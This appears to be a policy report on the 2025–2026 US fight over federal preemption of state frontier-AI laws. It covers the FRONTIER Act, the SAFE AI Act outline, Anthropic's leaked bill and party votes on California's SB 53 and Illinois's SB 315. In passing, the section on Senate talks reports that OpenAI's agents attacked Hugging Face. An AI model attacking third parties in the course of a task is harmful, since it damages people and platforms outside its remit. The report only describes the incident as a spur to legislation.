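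On December 11 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Preemption has to rest on the Constitution, a treaty or an act of Congress, so a president cannot displace state law by order alone. The order worked indirectly. It set up a task force to sue states, threatened their broadband money, and told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for existing federal powers that might override some of those laws. It put no duties on AI developers.

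The order also directed White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. The exemption was shrewd because child safety had been the most popular cause of the 2025 coalition. Without it, the remaining opponents of preemption would have to defend less familiar laws on frontier models, hiring software and training data.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

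Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the first bipartisan bill to combine preemption with substantial federal rules. They had disagreed in May 2025, when Obernolte defended the moratorium in committee and Trahan voted to remove it. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan said that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, had persuaded her to support the bill. The two sponsors argued that a law on such a technology would last only "if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

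They released the 269-page draft on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers could owe up to $1 million for each day they broke the rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that large developers would have to hire government-licensed auditors, and that employers would have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

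In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people and companies used AI, so the clause was much narrower than the moratorium. Trahan's office listed some of the laws it would displace, including California's law on training data, written by Jacqui Irwin, and part of its law on detecting AI-generated content, written by Josh Becker. Irwin and Becker were two of the Democrats who had turned against SB 1047.

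The draft would also have displaced the main state laws on frontier models, which are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" these laws, since it copied much of their content. But its reporting rule was weaker than those in New York and Illinois, which give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The draft gave them 15 days unless somebody was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

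The clause's reach was also unclear. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived. But if the law required a company to change how it trained the model behind the chatbot, a court might have called that regulating development.

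### Who opposed the draft

Much of the 2025 alliance reunited to oppose the draft. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed its preemption clause, as did the ACLU, a civil liberties organization, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said the draft would turn the floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI had started running advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position before she released the text.

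Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected more mildly. He praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Carson called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake", while Steinhauser seemed willing to accept it in exchange for stronger federal protections. This difference had not mattered in 2025, when Congress was offering them nothing in return for preemption.

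Bullock writes that if the draft had clearly displaced only the three state laws on frontier models, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would have supported it or stayed neutral, and so would other opponents such as child safety advocates. This is one man's estimate, and he speaks with more authority about safety researchers than about parents' groups. But it suggests that some opponents objected to the wording of the clause and not to preemption itself.

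The draft also divided Democrats. Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia helped release it, but the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Progressive groups had called Ted Lieu and the commission's other leaders too close to the industry, so Democrats who were friendly to technology companies evidently did not always accept preemption.

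Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulating AI was urgent, but said the sponsors had not built a consensus for their terms. He told Roll Call that the commission would finish its own plan by the end of the year, for use "when Democrats are in control next year". He also had a reason to wait, since Democrats who expected to win the midterms could hope for better terms in 2027 than Obernolte was offering in 2026. Trahan was in effect betting that the danger was too urgent to leave until then.

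Republican leaders were no more supportive of the draft. Scalise favored preemption but would not say how long it should last or which laws it should cover, and said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for a bill. Only two of the four members who joined Trahan and Obernolte in releasing the draft sat on that committee, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

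### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23 the same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept the rules for frontier models and dropped the rest, including the layoff notices. The bill sorts developers into groups by size. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
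|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Let a licensed outside organization assess its safety measures at least every six months |

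The outside organization would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. The more useful a model is expected to be, the more risk the standard would allow. Bullock had complained that under the June draft a developer could hire an auditor and then ignore the advice. The July bill seems to have the same weakness in ordinary cases. A developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about each recommendation and publish a redacted version of the report, but the bill sets no specific penalty for doing too little.

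The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violators could be fined up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause may have appealed to companies after June 12, when, Bullock recounts, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Anthropic had no hearing, but under the FRONTIER Act a company could demand one within ten days of receiving an order,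 and the government would have to justify the order.

Under the bill, the new federal official in charge of AI security could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply, only Congress could extend the law to them. Governor Newsom had raised a similar concern in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047 partly because small models might be as dangerous as large ones.

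### Which state laws the FRONTIER Act would displace

The preemption clause is narrower than the June version. It covers three subjects, all limited to catastrophic risk: what developers must disclose, how outsiders audit them and how they report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. States could still pass laws to protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could choose to enforce the federal rules in court. But the clause has no end date, while the June version would have expired after three years.

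The clause's wording would probably lead to legal disputes. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A state could argue that obligations already in force when Congress acts are not new, though the sponsors evidently meant to bar those too. The clause also doesn't clearly cover SB 1047's central duty of reasonable care, because that duty is not a disclosure, audit, or reporting requirement. A state might be able to impose that duty but not require a safety plan. Companies would surely argue that such a law obstructed the federal one, which is a ground for implied preemption.

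These changes won over some safety advocates. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill "the strongest federal frontier bill to date", though not a perfect one. Scott Peters, who again joined the sponsors, had asked Newsom in 2024 to veto SB 1047, arguing in a letter that methods of testing AI models were too immature to put into law. By 2026 he was sponsoring a federal bill that depended on outside testing. The methods had improved in two years, but a member of Congress probably also found such rules easier to accept when Congress was writing them.

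However, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the day its sponsors introduced it, when the House sent it to two committees.

### The case for one national standard

The usual argument for a national standard is that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) makes this argument. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes it too, calling a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The argument is fairly weak so far for frontier models, because only three states have comprehensive laws on them, and those laws are so similar that the June draft could borrow from all three.

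Bullock has a better argument, although he opposed the June draft. He reasons that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, only the federal government will have the money, experts and constitutional authority to deal with it. An agency can't learn to regulate a complicated technology in a few months, so it has to start before the emergency.

Bullock uses auditing as an example. Illinois requires developers to hire outside auditors but gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Since the developer chooses and pays the auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble. The Commerce Department could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of bad ones. California's law has a similar gap. Bullock says that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a bare, general document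 and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. A federal agency could demand one if it had the power to set minimum requirements.

These arguments support a strong federal law, but most of them apply equally to a federal floor. A licensed federal auditor would be just as competent if Illinois also required an audit, although the company might have to pay for both. To justify a ceiling, supporters also need to argue that Congress won't pass a strong law without one. Subramanyam came close to arguing this when he said the country needed a bill "that can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law". In July 2026, such a bill needed the votes of Republicans who wanted preemption and the signature of a president who had already tried to impose it by executive order.

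That is a serious argument, and people who reject it have to explain how else they would get 60 votes in the Senate. But a permanent ceiling also makes every state depend on how well one agency does its job. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If his department wrote weak rules, California could not pass stronger ones. Researchers and legislators would also have fewer policies to compare. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" trying different approaches to AI. The federal bills borrowed their main ideas from those experiments.

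### The Senate talks, the Accord and Anthropic's bill

Several AI incidents in the summer of 2026 made members of Congress more willing to act. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ten House members wrote to their leaders on September 16 to demand urgent legislation. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists Obernolte among the signers, along with Lieu and Foushee, whose commission had rejected his draft in June. The signers agreed that Congress should advance bipartisan bills on oversight, security and transparency, but they did not say what should happen to state laws.

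In the Senate, Ted Cruz was by then negotiating with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that they were considering a legal duty for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. They were also considering letting the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. In 2025 Cruz had wanted to suspend state laws without replacing them. Now he was discussing rules in some ways tougher than SB 1047, though he still wanted federal law to override state law.

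The three senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear which state laws their proposal would displace. They were still arguing about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, Cruz's main opponent over the moratorium, was not part of the group, and by October she had published her own framework for frontier AI. Londono responded that a federal law would be worth having only if it preempted state laws.

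Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, he and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. A December Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

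The Accord does not override any state law, because a promise between companies and a president can't do that. It also creates no fines and no power to block a model. Companies that have agreed to outside audits will find it harder to argue that a law requiring audits is unworkable. They can now argue that such a law is unnecessary, although Scott Wiener's 2024 objection to voluntary promises applies to this one too.

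On October 16, Politico published the confidential text of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could block a model first, and the company would have to challenge the order afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill in Congress, a reaction The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

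Anthropic's text would also have overridden some state laws. The company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had argued against the moratorium in 2025, so its bill briefly put it at odds with many of its old allies over preemption. But a company can consistently oppose a ban on state laws that comes with no federal rules and accept one that includes them.

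### Two proposals that keep stronger state laws

In November Trahan made a large concession to her critics with a revised proposal that would let states keep stronger laws. In July she had presented the FRONTIER Act as "a single, clear national standard", but the revised proposal would set only a minimum, so states that chose to exceed it would still have different rules.

On November 19, three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes requirements much like those of the FRONTIER Act, including safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The main difference is preemption, as Jacobs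 called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

Maloy said the outline "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Nine months earlier, the White House had helped stop a bill on frontier models in Utah's legislature. Maloy is a Republican who accepts federal duties for developers and also defends the states, so her position is closer than almost anyone's to what the whole 2025 coalition might have supported. But she was the outline's only Republican sponsor, and the three members were still collecting comments and had not yet written the bill.

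### Where the allies of 2025 separate

The proposals differ on whether federal law should set a floor or a ceiling for state laws, which dangers it should address, and whether it should regulate what companies do or mainly make them disclose it. The table shows the positions of some of the main actors. For politicians who took no clear position on a federal floor, it shows their position on the moratorium instead.

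| Actor | Floor or ceiling | Main concern | Rules for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026 | Ceiling on three subjects | Catastrophe | Disclosure and audits, with binding orders in an emergency |
| Cruz, in the Senate talks | Ceiling | Catastrophe | A duty of care and a power to block models |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Ceiling over some state laws | Catastrophe | Outside evaluation, with blocking only through a court |
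| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Floor | Catastrophe | Disclosure and outside checks, with emergency powers |
| Steinhauser | Ceiling only if federal rules protect as much | Catastrophe, but also children | Government vetting before release |
| Blackburn | Ceiling once federal protections exist | Children and artists | Binding protections |
| Hawley | Opposed the moratorium | Jobs, children and catastrophe | Government testing before release |
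| Sanders | Opposed the moratorium | Jobs, ownership and catastrophe | A ban on superintelligence |

The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and ARI are missing because their opposition to the June draft answers only the first question.

Marsha Blackburn is the clearest example of an ally who had shared only an opponent with the others. She had never objected to preemption as such, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act among the proposals for a national framework. Hawley instead introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would make developers submit advanced models to federal testing before release, a much stronger rule than anything in the June draft.

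Child safety groups would give up the least in a deal like the FRONTIER Act. It exempts state laws that protect minors, without the "undue or disproportionate burden" condition that ended the compromise between Cruz and Blackburn. If Congress passed it, these groups could keep their chatbot laws and leave the coalition. AI safety advocates would then lose their most persuasive partners and have to defend state laws on frontier models, which far fewer voters have heard of.

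Safety advocates would have to give up the chance of California or New York going further, in return for licensed auditors and federal power to stop a dangerous model. In July, some, like Knapp, thought this was a good trade. It is a reasonable choice for someone who fears a catastrophe in the next few years, because no state can do much about a model that endangers the whole country. It is less attractive to someone who expects changes in the technology to soon make Congress's first law out of date.

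Unions had something to gain from the June draft, which required notice of layoffs caused by AI, but the July bill dropped that requirement. It also would have left in place most of the state laws that unions care about, since rules for employers who use AI don't concern catastrophic risk. So a union could stay neutral on the FRONTIER Act without losing much, but it had no particular reason to support the bill.

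Partners who object on principle are the hardest to satisfy. A Republican who thinks states should govern themselves would not be satisfied by better auditors and would accept only a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. Hawley or Steve Bannon might accept federal power over the companies, but they would want the government to approve models before release and would have to settle for published plans and emergency orders. Companies and many of the Republicans who want preemption would resist a requirement for approval before release.

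By late 2026, most of the 2025 allies who were interested in frontier models accepted some form of published safety plans, incident reports and outside checks. So did Obernolte, who had been on the other side. But the allies had no common position on federal preemption, the issue that had united them, because in 2025 they only had to agree that the states should not lose their powers without getting something in return.

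### What changes when Democrats control Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Republicans will no longer be able to pass a ban on state AI laws in a budget bill without Democratic votes, as they tried in 2025. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who all voted to remove the 2025 moratorium, will decide which AI bills get a hearing there.

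Congress may still not pass a federal floor. Most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. They also have to choose among the plan that Lieu's commission promised, Trahan's revision, the SAFE AI Act and Cantwell's framework, while Bernie Sanders wants something far more drastic than any of these.

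The change makes it easier for opponents of preemption to wait. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws remain and other states can add to them, so the companies that want a national standard now need a new law more than their opponents do. To get one, those companies may have to offer stronger rules or accept a federal minimum that states can exceed. But under the executive order of December 2025, the administration can keep challenging state laws in court without a vote in Congress, whichever party runs the committees.

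## How parties voted on later state laws for frontier AI

While Congress argued over whether to override state laws on frontier models, three states passed such laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Votes on these bills are a better test of whether left-right ideology predicts positions on AI than votes on the 2025 moratorium, because each bill dealt only with AI, so legislators did not have to weigh it against tax cuts. The laws are also similar enough to compare, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized". If ideology predicts positions on AI, most Republicans should have opposed all three bills, with more opposition to the bills that required more of companies.

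### How SB 53 lost its Republican votes

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, reporting of safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put those recommendations into SB 53. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

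The main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which MultiState (2025) summarizes as incidents that injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks they find in models they use internally, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The law sets up a channel for reporting serious safety incidents and protects employees who warn about dangers. It also bars California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, applying within the state the argument for uniform rules that AI companies make to Congress.

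SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. The earlier bill would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 makes a company publish a safety plan and follow it, but lets the company decide most of what the plan says. Its maximum penalty is $1 million. Under SB 1047 a first penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, which is at least $10 million for any model the bill covered.

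The first version of SB 53 was weaker still. When the state Senate voted on it in May 2025, it only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. An early committee analysis on the CalMatters page lists no opponents. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 (California Legislature, 2025). All ten Republican senators voted yes, including Shannon Grove, who had voted against SB 1047 twice. Josh Becker, the Silicon Valley Democrat who had turned against SB 1047, also voted yes.

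In July Wiener added the duty to publish safety plans, and the agreement began to break down. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Assembly's judiciary committee had approved the bill 12 to 0 on July 1. When the privacy committee voted on the longer bill two weeks later, nobody voted no, but at least five of its 15 members did not vote. By then, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

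Legislators amended the bill, mostly in the companies' favor. They dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold, which they had set at $100 million in July, to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature (2025). KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, fairly describes the result. Anthropic supported the bill.

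The final votes were partisan anyway. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 the next day. The names in the California State Assembly's journal show that all 55 Democrats who voted were in favor. Among the 20 Republicans, four voted yes, seven voted no and nine did not vote. The party difference among those who voted was

|55/55 − 4/11| ≈ 0.64

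The nine Republicans who did not vote on SB 53 were probably present and seem to have chosen not to vote, since all nine voted on a gambling bill that appears just before it in the journal. SB 53 divided the parties, but Republicans did not treat it as a test of party loyalty. When they were united on another bill that day, about public financing of election campaigns, all 20 voted against it.

### Whom the weaker bill won over

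Two of the eleven Assembly Republicans who voted on SB 1047 in 2024 supported it. Wiener left most of what companies disliked about that bill out of SB 53, and four of the eleven Assembly Republicans who voted on SB 53 supported it.

The larger change was among Democrats. Seven had voted against SB 1047 in the Assembly, and none voted against SB 53. Jacqui Irwin, who had supported SB 1047 in committee and later turned against it, voted for SB 53. Some of the change came from turnover, since two of the seven, Evan Low and Luz Rivas, had left the Assembly. The party difference among members who voted fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.64. Among all members, counting nonvoters as not supporting the bill, it rose from 0.62 to 0.72.

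This is good evidence that left-right ideology influenced the votes. The Democrats who opposed SB 1047 seem to have objected to that particular bill, because they or their successors accepted a milder one. Most Republicans did not support either. Ideology does not so easily explain why all ten Republican senators had supported SB 53 in May, unless they objected to new duties for companies rather than to AI laws in general. The bill's protections for employees who report dangers would place little burden on a developer with nothing to hide.

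### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December, and the final law is closer to SB 53. Starting in January 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

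While the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision, MultiState suggested that matching laws in two large states might be easier to defend against federal preemption. Part of the industry remained hostile to the bill, or at least to its sponsors. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat one of them, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress.

The table in the next part has no party count for New York because the count would measure support for the stronger June text, not the final law.

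### Illinois passed the strictest law with the least opposition

Illinois's SB 315 also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and update them every year, report serious incidents, and hire an independent auditor every year. Duball and White (2026), in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, call the audit requirement the first of its kind and say the law might be the most stringent in any state. The plan and audit requirements take effect in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

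Because of its audits, Illinois's SB 315 is closer to SB 1047 than California's later law, SB 53, is. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Republican opposition grew with the burden on companies, we would expect these votes to be more partisan than California's on SB 53, but they were not.

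These totals do not identify the parties of the five senators who voted no, but they limit how far apart the parties can have been. Illinois has 40 Democratic senators and 19 Republicans. Even if every Democrat voted yes, at least 12 Republicans must have joined them to reach 52. If all five no votes came from Republicans, the party difference was

|40/40 − 12/17| ≈ 0.29

and any other division of the votes gives a smaller number. The table uses the same reasoning for the House, which has 78 Democrats and 40 Republicans. For the Senate's final vote on SB 53, it assumes that all eight no votes were Republican, which seems likely after the Assembly's vote the day before.

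| Vote | Total: yes, no, not voting | Democrats: yes, no, not voting | Republicans: yes, no, not voting | Party difference among voters | Party difference among all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Senate, May 2025 (early version) | 37, 0, 3 | 27, 0, 3 | 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| SB 53, Assembly, September 2025 | 59, 7, 14 | 55, 0, 5 | 4, 7, 9 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| SB 53, Senate, September 2025 | 29, 8, 3 | – | – | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
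| SB 315, Illinois Senate, May 2026 | 52, 5, 2 | – | – | at most 0.29 | at most 0.37 |
| SB 315, Illinois House, May 2026 | 110, 0, 8 | – | – | 0 | at most 0.20 |

In the first row, the share of all members who voted yes is higher for Republicans than for Democrats, the reverse of the usual pattern, because every Republican voted yes and three Democrats missed the vote.

### Burden on companies or support from companies?

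In California, opposition rose with the burden a bill imposed, but not in proportion. The party difference in the Assembly was only 0.05 higher on SB 1047 than on SB 53, although SB 1047 would have imposed a far greater burden. Illinois does not fit this pattern, because its SB 315 is stricter than SB 53 but the votes on it were much less partisan.

Business support or opposition fits all these votes better. The early committee analysis of SB 53 listed no opposition, and Republican senators supported the bill unanimously in May. After the Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups opposed the longer version, most Republicans stopped supporting it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chamber fought SB 1047, and only three Republicans in the legislature voted for its final version. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and no House Republican voted against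 it.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 315 two years later, even though both bills required yearly audits. It probably changed its position out of self-interest. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists urged Illinois lawmakers to help establish a "de facto" national standard. A third law similar to SB 53 adds little work, apart from the audits, for a company that already has to follow SB 53. If enough states copy one another, OpenAI gets something close to the single national rule it wanted from Congress.

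The left-right explanation is compatible with all of this. Conservatives generally trust business groups to know which rules are harmful, so Republicans would oppose a bill when the Chamber does and object less when the companies are content. Ideology would then lead Republicans to listen to companies, whose interests would determine how they vote on a particular bill. The votes cannot show whether Republicans follow companies for this reason or are simply responding to lobbying.

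The two states also differ in other ways. Illinois voted in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. That model's hacking ability persuaded Lori Trahan that Congress had to act, and some Republicans may have drawn the same conclusion. It is less likely that Illinois Republicans are simply more open to regulating technology, since most of the party's state senators seem to have opposed the 2021 bill on racial bias in AI hiring.

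The Illinois Republicans also risked little by voting yes. Democrats could have passed SB 315 without them, so voting no would only have put them on record against a safety law that the regulated companies supported. The White House would have gained little by pressing them. It had helped stop a Republican bill on frontier models in Utah three months earlier, but Republicans controlled that legislature, so their votes decided whether the bill became law.

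Companies' support for a bill also depends partly on bargaining over its text. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) notes that senators adopted four floor amendments before they passed the bill. Such amendments can remove objections that would otherwise lead to no votes. The final vote of 110 to 0 shows that Illinois legislators found a text almost everyone could accept, but they might have divided by party over an earlier draft. SB 53 went through similar bargaining and still split the parties, so its vote is more informative than the one in Illinois.

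### What Republican-led states passed instead

Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states that passed frontier AI laws. Republican-led states have also passed AI laws, but mostly on other subjects. Arkansas banned sexually explicit AI images of real people. In 2025 Utah restricted what companies may do with data people give to mental health chatbots. Texas passed a broader law that year, which prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime and limits some government uses of AI. Montana instead passed a "right to compute" law, which makes it harder for the state to restrict people's use of computing.

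Republican support for these laws is a poor guide to the party's view of SB 53. A ban on explicit deepfakes mainly restricts the people who make or share them, and a limit on government use of AI restricts officials. Neither requires an AI company to explain to the state how it tests its products. Chatbot laws are more like SB 53 because they require companies to change how they treat users, but they address harms to children or patients that most voters can easily imagine. The Texas law applies to developers, but its prohibition depends on intent, so a company that carelessly builds a dangerous model would not violate that prohibition.

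Most states that Democrats govern have not passed a law on frontier models either, so conservative opposition alone does not explain why so few states have one. Duties on AI companies are rare everywhere, appearing in only about one in eight of the state AI laws that the Institute for Family Studies counted. California and New York had unusual reasons to go first, including large technology industries and legislatures with the staff to write such bills.

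Votes are also missing for most of the bills that failed. Illinois had a second bill called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with similar duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), the Senate sent it back to a committee on May 22, within days of passing SB 315. Legislators had probably chosen one of two overlapping bills, but a bill that fails because one party strongly opposes it can leave the same record.

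The lack of a floor vote matters most in Utah. Doug Fiefia's bill counts as a failure in a conservative state, but a House committee had approved it unanimously before the White House objected. If the full House had voted that week, the result might have been closer to Illinois's than to California's.
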